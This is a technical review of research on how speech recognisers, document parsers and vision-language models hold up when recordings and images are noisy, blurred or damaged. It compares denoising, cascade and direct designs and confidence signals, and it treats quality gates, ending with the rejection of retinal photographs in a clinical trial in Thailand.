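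### When enhancement helps

Other results favour enhancement. Islam and colleagues cite a single-microphone denoiser that cut word errors by more than 30% on CHiME-4, a standard test of speech in noisy places. They also cite a neural echo canceller that cut errors by up to 57% compared with older cancellers. Echo cancellation has an advantage over ordinary denoising because the device has access to the signal its own loudspeaker is playing and can subtract it.

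Microphone arrays have a similar advantage, since they capture information that a single microphone misses. If four microphones pick up the same voice with independent noise, aligning and adding their signals multiplies the speech power by 16 and the noise power by four, which raises the SNR by 6 dB. None of the three studies above tested an array, though Chondhekar and colleagues list this as future work.

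Another approach is to train the denoiser to improve recognition. *Purification Before Fusion* (2026) describes a system that combines sound with video of the speaker, tested with babble at −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech. Training the denoiser to preserve the features that a recogniser extracts tended to improve accuracy more than training it to reproduce the clean spectrogram. This compares two training targets, so it doesn't show that an audio-only recogniser like Whisper would benefit from a denoiser.

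A less demanding remedy is to mix some of the noisy original back into the denoised sound. Iwamoto and colleagues, cited by De Oliveira and colleagues, proposed this after finding that distortion from the denoiser harms recognition more than leftover noise does.

There is little evidence for very low SNR. Chondhekar and colleagues warn that their result may not hold below 0 dB, and the listening experiment went down only to −2.5 dB. At ordinary noise levels with one microphone, a sensible default is to send the unprocessed recording to the recogniser and keep any denoised copy for people to listen to. An operator who wants to denoise can check the effect by transcribing a few hundred recordings with and without denoising.

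### Ten ways to ask for a transcript

General audio models need a written instruction, which adds another setting. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten paraphrases of a request to transcribe the speech and output nothing else. One English version was "In english, transcribe the audio. Provide only the transcript." Another began by telling the model it was a speech recognition engine. The model transcribed every recording under all ten wordings, and the table shows the standard deviation of the ten error rates.

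| Speakers | Chinese (points) | English (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 46.1 | 0.6 or less |
| Regional or foreign accents | 13.7 | 0.6 or less |
| Older adults | 8.3 | 0.6 or less |

The standard deviation for Chinese children, 46.1, is so large that at least one wording probably produced an error rate well above 100%. If all ten rates lay between 0 and 100%, about half would have to be near each extreme, which is unlikely for a model with an error rate of 58.6% under the standard instruction. One wording with a rate about 150 points above the other nine would produce this standard deviation.

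The test used different instructions for each language, so awkward Chinese phrasing may explain part of the contrast with English. It also covered only one model. Still, a developer who tunes the wording on English adult speech would not notice the problem. An operator should record the exact instruction and the model version, and repeat the tests after changing either. Dedicated recognisers usually take a language code, which leaves less room for variation caused by wording.

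Adding a warning to the prompt doesn't seem to make up for a bad transcript either. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) told four language models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors. Averaged over seven noise levels, accuracy changed by less than a point for three of the models and fell by 3.5 points for the fourth.

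### Cascades and direct audio models

A direct audio model answers from the sound, so in principle it can avoid errors that a cascade would pass from the transcript to the answer. *AHELM* compared 14 such models with three cascades that each combined a dedicated recogniser with GPT-4o. In its robustness test, the systems transcribed audiobook readings with added noise. The table shows the best five of the 17 systems and two of the weaker ones.

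| Rank | System | Type | WER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct | 3.9 |
| 2 | GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o | Cascade | 4.6 |
| 3 | GPT-4o Transcribe + GPT-4o | Cascade | 4.7 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Direct | 4.9 |
| 5 | Whisper-1 + GPT-4o | Cascade | 5.3 |
| 13 | Qwen2-Audio | Direct | 39.9 |
| 14 | GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | Direct | 45.1 |

Some of the high error rates may have little to do with noise. *AHELM* reports that Qwen2-Audio tended to put "The speech is in English, saying" before a correct transcript. Those six words would add about 30 percentage points to the error rate on a 20-word sentence. The test also favours cascades, because their first stage is transcription.

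Later studies tested the systems on tasks beyond transcription. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested four direct models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. For each of the three open models, Billa also built a cascade from Whisper and the model's own language model. Ultravox, one of the open models, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found words of the transcript in Ultravox's internal activations, which suggests that even this direct model forms a kind of transcript.

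The cascades were more robust to babble noise. On the positive-or-negative task, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.0 points higher than a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B on clean speech but 5.6 points lower at 0 dB.

Jung and Choi found the opposite in Korean. They mixed noise into 1,500 synthetic spoken questions about written passages and compared Qwen2.5-Omni, a direct model, with a cascade of Whisper and a closely related language model. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

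| Condition | Cascade | Direct model | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 72.3 | 76.1 | 3.8 |
| 0 dB | 67.8 | 72.5 | 4.7 |
| −5 dB | 59.0 | 65.2 | 6.2 |
| −10 dB | 45.6 | 55.5 | 9.9 |

Transcription errors can't explain most of the gap between the cascade and the direct model at moderate noise levels, because the cascade's language model scored only 72.9 even when given the original text of the questions. The direct model was better at the task itself. Down to 0 dB, the two lost similar amounts, 4.5 points for the cascade and 3.6 for the direct model. The direct model was clearly more robust only below 0 dB, where the noise was stronger than the speech.

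The two studies used different languages, tasks and models. Billa used other people talking as noise, while Jung and Choi used noise clips without speech. Both studies used synthetic voices for these tests, and none of the direct models in the three comparisons is newer than 2025. These results don't show which design is more robust, so a company choosing between current products would have to test both designs on its own calls.

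The designs also fail in different ways. In one Korean example, Whisper transcribed a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty as one about "the first dynasty", so the language model received the wrong question. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples at 5 dB in which a direct model interpreted a request correctly despite a badly garbled transcript. In another, the direct model identified the type of request but output "rock" instead of "rap", while the cascade had a correct transcript and kept the right word. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either failure occurs.

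A cascade has a practical advantage for names, doses and account numbers because someone can compare its transcript with the recording. Tay and colleagues similarly argue for keeping an explicit transcript, because errors inside a direct model may be harder to detect and correct. An operator who prefers a direct model can still run a separate recogniser alongside it and send calls to a person when the two disagree on a number.

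## When a damaged input is combined with others

A second medium can supply information the first has lost, as lip movements do for speech in a noisy room. It can also lead the model to ignore or misread good evidence in the first. The same system may show both effects, depending on which medium is damaged and how badly.

### Lip movements and lost sound

Noise and lip-reading cause different confusions between sounds. "M" and "n" are hard to tell apart in noise, but the lips close only for "m". "P" and "b" look the same on the lips but usually sound different. Overall, lip movements convey less about speech than audio does. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) explains that audio carries the full speech signal in fine time steps, while video has a lower frame rate and many speech sounds look nearly identical.

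In *LRS-VoxMM*, Kwak, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much video helps speech recognition on 2,146 clips of conversation from online videos. They mixed in noise at least as strong as the speech (−5 to 0 dB), and in a harsher version they also added echo and removed high frequencies. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Recogniser and input | Original | Noise | Noise, echo and narrow bandwidth |
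| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-AVSR, sound only | 11.8 | 15.9 | 64.4 |
| Llama-AVSR, sound and video | 11.4 | 14.4 | 36.6 |
| Auto-AVSR, sound only | 13.2 | 19.1 | 52.6 |
| Auto-AVSR, sound and video | 11.0 | 17.2 | 42.1 |

Llama-AVSR read lips poorly, with an error rate of 70.7% on video without sound. Adding video to the audio still cut the error rate by 28 percentage points in the harshest condition, compared with half a point on the original recordings.

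These figures probably overstate how much video helps, because Kwak and colleagues removed clips with hidden mouths, strong side views or video out of sync with the sound. The sound-only and audio-visual versions of each recogniser are also separately trained models, so video isn't the only difference between them.

Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, ran the same two recognisers on clean sound, where video had little to repair.

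| Speech | Auto-AVSR, sound only | Auto-AVSR, with video | Llama-AVSR, sound only | Llama-AVSR, with video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed commands (GRID) | 12.6 | 21.5 | 42.3 | 84.1 |
| Volunteers reading sentences (TCD-TIMIT) | 6.7 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Fixed commands, exaggerated speech (LombardGrid) | 14.0 | 11.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 |

The commands have an unusual grammar ("place blue in b 7 please") that the recognisers were not trained on, and adding video doubled Llama-AVSR's error rate on them. The LombardGrid speakers heard loud noise through headphones, which makes people exaggerate their lip movements. This exaggeration made video useful to Auto-AVSR but not to Llama-AVSR.

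A bad camera angle did little harm to Auto-AVSR when it also had clean sound. Moving from a front view to a profile raised its error rate from 64.9% to 92.5% when it had only the lips, but from 11.6% to 11.9% when it had sound as well. Its error rate on sound alone was 14.0%, so even the profile view helped a little. Most of the accuracy came from the clean sound, though, and the recogniser would depend more on the picture if the recording were noisy.

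### When text and image disagree

Text that accompanies an image may be wrong, and contradict the image, because a parser misread the page or a user mistyped the question. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied such conflicts with 2,765 questions, each paired with an image and a passage that support different answers, such as an image of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They blurred the images in steps, replaced a growing share of the words in the passages, and measured which answer four small open models preferred.

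With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image on scanned documents but the text on real-world scenes. On the documents, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to switch its preference to the text. Its preference changed more gradually on the real-world scenes, probably because such blur hides small print but not large shapes.

Barua and colleagues describe the model's preference as a sum:

preference = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior

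Each term is a log-odds, positive if it favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the image's. The prior is the model's preference when neither source is present, and the two weights β_T and β_V allow for a bias towards one medium. Suppose both weights are 1, the prior is 0, the passage contributes +3 and the image −4. The total is −1, which gives the text's answer a probability of 27%. If blur halves the image's contribution and the passage stays the same, the total becomes +1 and the probability rises to 73%.

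The researchers measured the effect of each kind of evidence by showing the models one medium at a time. The sum of the two effects explained 80 to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for the fourth. A rule that follows whichever medium produced the more confident preference explained only 45 to 61%, so the models appear to blend the two sources.

This helps explain why earlier studies disagree. Some reported a "blind faith in text", while *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that some models relied on the caption and others on the image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) lists the relevance of the text, the order of the inputs and model size as further influences. If models weigh evidence, they will often follow the text simply because it states an answer outright. They can also favour the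 text when the image is sharp but its evidence is weak. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models stopped correcting a wrong object count in the prompt as the number of objects in the picture grew.

Text also dominates when models receive three media. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) started with video, sound and text that all presented the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced one or more of them with material about something else. Replacing the text lowered the accuracy of ten models by 19.5 points on average, while replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 and replacing the sound had very little effect. People could identify the subject from any one medium 93 to 95% of the time, which the researchers take as proof that the three were equally informative. This result applies only to people, and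 models may still read text more reliably than they recognise sounds.

When all three media were wrong, human annotators judged in about 98% of cases that the model should decline to answer. VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 gave the right response less than 20% of the time when asked directly. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step reduced how often it declined from 81% to 51%. The models' average confidence stayed between roughly 60% and 100%.

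### Damage to several media at once

The loss from damaging two media together equals the sum of their separate losses only by coincidence. If either medium is enough to answer a question, damaging one causes few errors but damaging both causes many. Compared with Llama-AVSR's results on undamaged sound and video, removing the video added 0.5 points of error, heavily distorting the sound added 25.2, and doing both added 53.0, about twice the sum. If a question needs both media, some of the answers the second kind of damage would spoil are already wrong, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum. For example, two kinds of damage that each spoil 10% of answers together spoil 19% if they act independently and 10% if they affect the same questions.

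The work of Barua and colleagues suggests a simpler rule for the underlying evidence, which is that the contributions of the media add together. They fitted their weights on cases with at most one damaged medium, and the weighted sum still predicted preferences when both were damaged. Adding a term for interaction between the media made almost no difference. The effects of damage on accuracy may not add, even when its effects on the evidence do. If the log-odds of the right answer start at +5 and each kind of damage subtracts 3, the first lowers the probability of a right answer from 99% to 88%, and the second lowers it to 27%.

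However, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, found a pattern that this rule doesn't explain. They damaged the text, pictures and sound of 273 questions and tested 14 models on them. Heavy damage to one medium lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average. They tested a full set of combinations on four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all four did worst with heavy visual noise and lightly damaged text. With the same visual noise, damaging the text more heavily raised accuracy by several points, even though heavier text damage alone generally lowered it. In a narrower comparison, all 14 models showed the same reversal.

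The 14 results share the same questions, so they are not independent confirmations. Kang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models rely less on text when it is visibly broken. If so, text with a few missing words is more dangerous than gibberish because it still looks usable. Their figures also cover only pictures and recordings that people could still interpret, since annotators discarded over a third of the most heavily damaged ones.

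Similar trouble arises in speech recognition when a hand covers the speaker's mouth in a noisy room. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that bad video is especially harmful once the noise is as strong as the speech, because that is when lip movements are most useful for recognition. Training on damaged sound and video helped moderately. With visual damage new to the models, the average error rate was 5.2% with this training and 6.1 to 6.5% for two earlier methods. Those results come from recorded talks, where speech is unusually clear. Jain and Harte cite a test on Zoom calls in which Auto-AVSR's error rate with video rose from under 1% to over 33%.

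### Twelve fields on a form

Errors also accumulate within a single medium when a result depends on several correct readings. Suppose a system reads a form with 12 fields and gets each field right with probability p. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole form right with probability p¹², which is 78% when per-field accuracy is 98% and 54% when it is 95%.

Errors tend to cluster because one crease or shadow affects many fields. Recaptured pages lowered the average model's score in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* far more than mildly damaged ones did, so a mixed batch is unlikely to have one error rate throughout. If a model gets 99% of fields right on 900 good forms and 59% right on 100 bad ones, its average for the batch is still 95%.

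| 1,000 forms, 95% of fields right | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fields | 600 | 600 |
| Forms with no errors | 540 | 798 |
| Wrong fields per faulty form | 1.3 | 3.0 |

When errors cluster, far more forms are entirely right and checking is worthwhile. The 100 bad forms contain 82% of the wrong fields. If a clerk types those forms in by hand, 89% of the remaining forms are free of errors. If errors were independent, removing any 100 forms would leave that rate at 54%. Average field accuracy is the same in both cases, so an operator needs to count error-free forms as well as correct fields.

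### From a misread page to a wrong answer

Many document systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which splits parsed pages into passages, searches for those that match a question, and gives the best matches to a language model. A parsing error can therefore both keep the search from finding the right passage and put wrong words in the text the model receives.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces errors through both search and answering, using 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages. The search score measures how much of the evidence appears in the retrieved passages, and the answer scores measure overlap with the correct answer. All scores are out of 100.

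| Source of the text | Search | Answer, given the right page | Answer, whole system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected by people | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |

With the best parser, scores fell by about 15% at each of the two steps. If those losses were independent, the whole system would have lost about 28%, but it lost only 14%. A likely reason is that the same misread passages caused errors in both steps, though the comparison is rough because the scores measure different things. MinerU copied pages more accurately than Marker (edit distance 0.24 against 0.28) but did worse in search. When the researchers introduced recognition errors that affected the evidence for more than 60% of questions, most of the search tools and language models lost nearly half their performance.

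The parsers and language models in that study are now old, but newer work confirms that small faults in a page can lead to wrong answers later. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged pages before parsing them, then asked questions about the output. With the parser MinerU, 63.5% of answers were exactly right on clean pages and 63.1% when 0.10% of the page was erased. Marks that covered almost the same area (0.11%) but disturbed the layout lowered the figure to 56.2%. A keyword search also found the answer less often, 81.0% of the time instead of 94.6%. On an A4 page, 0.11% is about the area of a pen line 170 mm long and 0.4 mm thick. The researchers designed these marks to disturb the layout, so a typical scratch would probably do less harm.

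Some errors can be repaired before they affect the answer. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) reports that answers improved significantly when a language model corrected the raw OCR text first. Correction should work better for misspelt words than for amounts, since context rarely shows whether a digit was a 0 or a 6.

### Sending the page image as well

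An operator can also give the model the page image alongside the extracted text. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests that give the same models the same pages converted in several ways. The table shows the average percent accuracy of four commercial models when they received the pages containing the evidence.

| Documents | Text | Page image | Both |
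| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company support articles | 61.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Reports, papers and manuals (MMLongBench-Doc) | 56.4 | 65.9 | 65.5 |

Adding the image to the text gained 12.0 and 9.1 points, but the image alone provided most of that gain. The gain also doesn't show that the image corrected parsing errors, because over 90% of the questions about support articles needed visual evidence, such as a screenshot, that text can't fully convey. In *AtomCite* (2026), which tests whether models can check page citations, a stronger OCR engine increased the share of supported claims that models recognised by 8 to 15 points, but page images still produced better results.

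Models don't always make good use of both inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.8% of the support questions correctly from text and 74.1% from images. On 20.4% of the questions, exactly one of the two answers was correct, so the text answer was right and the image answer wrong on about 4%. Choosing the better input for each question would have given about 78% accuracy, but sending both gave 73.6%. On whole documents from the second collection, adding text to the images lowered the same model's accuracy from 69.0% to 62.3%. GPT-5.4, by contrast, gained 5.6 points from the added text on the support articles.

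The kind of evidence explains some of these differences. *Found but Not Read* (2026) reports that adding OCR text to page images raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points when the answer was in the text, and that an exact text layer roughly doubled the gain. When the answer was in a chart or figure, the added text made no difference or lowered accuracy. The overall gain on MMLongBench-Doc was only 0.4 points, in line with the table above. Most of the benefit also depended on the search finding the right pages.

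Jo and colleagues found smaller gains with 16,000 tokens per question, perhaps because the model could already read most of the text at that size. On their scientific documents, accuracy was 80.0% with page images alone, 54.0% with OCR of the relevant regions alone, and 82.9% with both. They used the known answers to locate those regions, as they had for their crops.

None of these experiments isolates the pages that a parser misread, so they don't show how often a model detects a contradiction between the image and the text. The conflict test by Barua and colleagues comes closest, and its result on documents is discouraging because slight blur was enough to make one model follow the text instead of the image. A bad photograph can cause the parser's mistake and also make it harder for the model to correct that mistake from the image. An operator could measure how often the model answers from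 the image by putting known errors into the extracted text of a few hundred pages, some sharp and some blurred.

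## Detecting inputs the system should not be trusted with

When a photograph or recording is too poor to use, a system can ask for another or pass the input to a person, but first it has to detect the problem. A quality gate is a check that accepts, rejects or redirects an input according to its measured quality. Nobody knows the right answer at that point, so the gate relies on indirect signals. It can measure the file itself, read the model's confidence, compare several answers, or check whether the model refused to answer.

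### Measuring the file

A common measure of sharpness compares each pixel with its four neighbours. The software computes

L = (sum of the four neighbours) − 4 × (the pixel)

and takes the variance of L over the whole image. Sharp edges give large values of L, and blur lowers the variance by making neighbouring pixels more alike. The check is fast enough to run on a phone before the upload, while the user can still take another picture.

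The measure can underestimate or overestimate sharpness. A sharp page with three lines of text has few edges, so it may score lower than a blurred page full of text. Noise raises the score because it makes neighbouring pixels differ. If every pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels out of 255, the variance of L rises by 20 × 5², or 500. Crisp black text adds about as much when just under 1% of the pixels lie along the edge of a stroke, so a blurred, noisy photograph can score as high as a sharp one. Resizing the image also changes the score.

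For a recording, software can estimate the SNR by separating speech from pauses. The power in the pauses is an estimate of the noise, and the stretches of speech contain speech and noise together:

estimated SNR = 10 × log₁₀((speech-stretch power − pause power) / pause power)

If the speech stretches have 11 times the power of the pauses, the estimated signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. Such estimates can identify the worst recordings, as they did for Keren and colleagues. But they can miss a second voice, which counts as speech, and clipping, which leaves the pauses quiet. A noise suppressor can also make the estimate misleadingly high, because it silences the pauses while weakening the consonants.

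These measures also take no account of the task. Blur spoils reading long before it spoils recognition, so each task needs its own limit.

### Confidence

A model's confidence comes in two forms. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which an operator can read from open models but often not from commercial ones. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, a simple version is the average:

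confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Erol used the geometric mean instead, which gives more weight to low values. Both means can hide a single doubtful digit. If an amount takes eight tokens, seven with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.93 and the geometric mean is 0.91, but the probability of the whole amount is only 0.47. For amounts and account numbers, the lowest token probability is probably a better warning than either mean.

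*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two forms of confidence on damaged photographs. Two open models, each with about 2 billion parameters, chose from four options to name the dish in each of 100 food photographs, then repeated the task with six kinds of simulated damage at three levels each. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

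| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers, approx. | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 95 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous concludes that internal confidence is a better signal than stated confidence except in severe low light. The evidence for this is limited because most conditions produced very few errors. On clean photographs there was one wrong answer, so an AUROC of 0.92 means only that this answer had lower confidence than 92% of the right ones. Internal confidence did outperform stated confidence under every kind of damage in the table except severe low light, which gives the conclusion some support. In severe low light,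 the only condition with many errors, internal confidence was little better than chance, and stated confidence did no worse.

The severe low-light condition cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. The accuracy of the second model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous recommends checking the image before the model sees it. Even a crude check of average brightness would catch most of these photographs, although it would also reject some legitimate pictures of dark scenes.

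Adjusting the confidence scores doesn't solve this problem. Researchers often measure how well confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. On clean photographs Qwen's confidence was slightly too low, so a correction fitted to those photographs raised it and reduced the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light Qwen was already overconfident, so the same correction increased the error from 0.650 to 0.756.

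Calibration error, whether low or high, doesn't show whether a model's confidence can pick out its mistakes. Erol concluded that the 4-bit Qwen model's confidence was useless for a gate because it was close to the maximum for right and wrong answers alike. Erol may well be right in practice, but the calibration measure puts all answers above 0.9 in one group, so it would miss a difference within that group, such as wrong answers at 0.998 and right ones at 0.9999.

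Thresholds also transfer badly between tasks. The smaller model in Erol's test gave most of its photo captions confidences of 0.37 to 0.63, although a lenient scoring rule marked 92.2% of its captions correct. A threshold of 0.7 would have rejected most of the captions.

Larger commercial models have shown the same overconfidence. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on questions about images with increasing noise, blur or compression. Accuracy fell while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. On a clean image, GPT-4 Vision identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With mild noise, it reported nothing unusual about the sheep, again with 95% confidence. The test used only 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and all three models are now old, so it is a poor guide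 to current products.

Internal confidence can also be misleading in speech recognition. The sentences a recogniser invents are fluent, so it can assign their words high probabilities even when the audio contains no speech.

### Asking more than once

An operator can also run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. One measure groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy:

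H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If seven of ten runs read an amount as 426 and three read it as 420, H is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) includes this measure among the eight detectors it tests, along with agreement between two prompts. Some of the other detectors look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activations before it has written anything.

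Repeated runs catch cases in which the model could give any of several answers, but they miss those in which it makes the same mistake every time, as it may when shrinking the image has made a 6 look exactly like a 0. They also require some randomness in the model's choice of words, since otherwise all ten runs will usually be identical. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one.

A second model is more likely to make different mistakes than the same model run again. For speech, the operator can compute the word error rate between the two models' transcripts and send recordings with a high rate to a person. This catches fewer errors if the models fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of two models misreads 40 of 200 poor images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about eight images, and comparing them still catches the errors on some of those because their answers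 differ. If both misread the same 40 images in the same way, the comparison catches nothing. Two models from the same family are therefore a poor choice for this check, as are two models where one was trained on the other's output, as Distil-Whisper was on Whisper's.

### When the model declines

A refusal is the easiest signal for a user to understand, but it is hard to count. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, uses a language model as a judge and counts a reply that expresses doubt but still picks an answer as an answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses one judge to decide whether the model declined and another to check whether it correctly named the missing evidence, so a refusal without a reason fails the second check. Refusal rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Counting hedged replies as answers makes sense for an invoice system,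 because software that copies the total into a field will drop any expression of doubt that came with it.

In the tests by Borszukovszki and colleagues, models refused to answer more often at high levels of damage, but the rate depended on the model and the kind of damage. On out-of-focus images, GPT-4 Vision refused far more often than the other two models, and its confidence was better calibrated. All three rarely refused when images were compressed. Accuracy excluded refusals, so a model could improve its score by refusing questions it would have got wrong.

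Models can also refuse for the wrong reason. Gemini declined eight times because its safety filter flagged the image, although none of the images was explicit. The researchers think the filter misclassified heavy distortion as explicit content. In WildASR, a speech system responded to a recording that was too short by apologising for being unable to listen to audio, which would not tell a user that the length was the problem. An operator should log such replies separately, since asking for a better picture or recording may not help.

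### Where the worst recordings get worse

Whatever signal the gate uses, someone has to choose the limit at which it rejects an input. Tay and colleagues propose transcribing the same recordings at increasing levels of one distortion, such as echo, and plotting the 90th percentile of the error rate, rather than the average, at each level. A program then looks for the elbow, the point where the curve begins to climb faster. An operator could refuse recordings with distortion beyond that point or send them to a person.

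Tay and colleagues demonstrate the method with one model, Qwen2-Audio, on English and Chinese speech with increasing echo. They leave it to future work to build a recogniser that withholds doubtful transcripts.

The elbow can move for reasons unrelated to the system, such as how the horizontal axis is spaced. WildASR has three levels of echo, with reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. Suppose the 90th percentile is 10% on clean recordings and 14%, 22% and 38% at those levels. One common way to find an elbow scales both axes from 0 to 1 and picks the point furthest below a straight line between the ends of the curve. The elbow is at 0.4 seconds if the horizontal axis is in seconds, but at 0.8 seconds if the four conditions are evenly spaced. Two operators with the same measurements could therefore set limits that differ by a factor of two.

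Sampling error adds to this. With 100 recordings at each level, ranked by error, the 95% interval for the 90th percentile runs from about the 84th to the 96th recording. The errors of those two recordings can differ widely when a few transcripts are badly wrong. With 1,000 recordings, the interval narrows to roughly the 88th to the 92nd percentile. A tester can check how stable a limit is by repeatedly resampling the recordings with replacement and finding the elbow each time.

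An elbow also doesn't show whether the errors before it are acceptable. Scaling the axes makes a rise from 4% to 5% look the same as a rise from 4% to 50%, so the operator also needs a maximum error rate. A limit based on the elbow applies to only one system, language and distortion, and a software update can change it. In use, the gate has to estimate the echo from the recording, which may also be noisy or clipped. A sensible operator would set the limit somewhat below the measured elbow and test it on recordings from the actual service.

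Another method, split-conformal abstention, uses a sample with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so a threshold set on flatbed scans carries no guarantee for phone photographs.

### A gate on 1,000 images

Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, of which 800 are good and 200 are poor. It misreads 3% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, which makes 24 + 40 = 64 errors. A gate is then added that rejects 80% of the poor images and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. This removes 160 poor and 40 good images, leaving 40 poor and 760 good. The system misreads about 31 of those that remain (22.8 + 8).

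The last column of the table assumes that the user can retake each rejected image immediately, that every retake is a good image, and that the gate again stops 5% of the retakes.

| | No gate | Gate | Gate with one retake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images answered | 1,000 | 800 | 990 |
| Expected errors | 64 | 30.8 | 36.5 |
| Error rate among answers | 6.4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Images turned away | 0 | 200 | 10 |

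The gate clearly does better than rejecting 200 images at random, which would have left about 51 errors. But the system would have read 167 of the 200 rejected images correctly, so the gate rejects about five correct answers for every error it prevents. If a clerk costs £1 for each rejected image and makes no mistakes, the gate pays for itself only when an error costs more than about £6.

That figure depends on how many images are poor. With 50 poor images in 1,000 instead of 200, the gate rejects about 88 images and prevents about nine errors, so an error has to cost more than £9 for the gate to save money. A gate that saves money on delivery drivers' photographs may lose money on an office's scans. The example also assumes that the poor images the gate stops are no more error-prone than those it misses. A gate that catches the worst ones would prevent more errors.

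The retake column shows why the timing of the check matters. A user who is told about the problem while still holding the invoice can retake the image in seconds. If the user is told a day later, the rejection may do more harm than the error it prevented.

### Patients with unusable photographs

A trial in Thailand of a system developed by Google showed that rejecting inputs can have drawbacks. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

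Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with limited resources could provide. To protect accuracy, the developers had designed the system to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

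Much of the burden fell on patients. The clinics told those with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing a day's pay or finding transport. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Retakes were slow because the system analysed images over the internet. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. The system's accuracy figure would not reflect any of these problems, because a rejection is not a wrong diagnosis.

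The burden may also fall more heavily on older people. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that, in a national screening programme, people with ungradable photographs were 72 years old on average, older than those whose screening succeeded. Of 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable, 61.6% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10.0% had signs of it, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. If the Thai patients were similar, the nurses were often right that a follow-up would find nothing, but ignoring every rejected image would have missed some disease.

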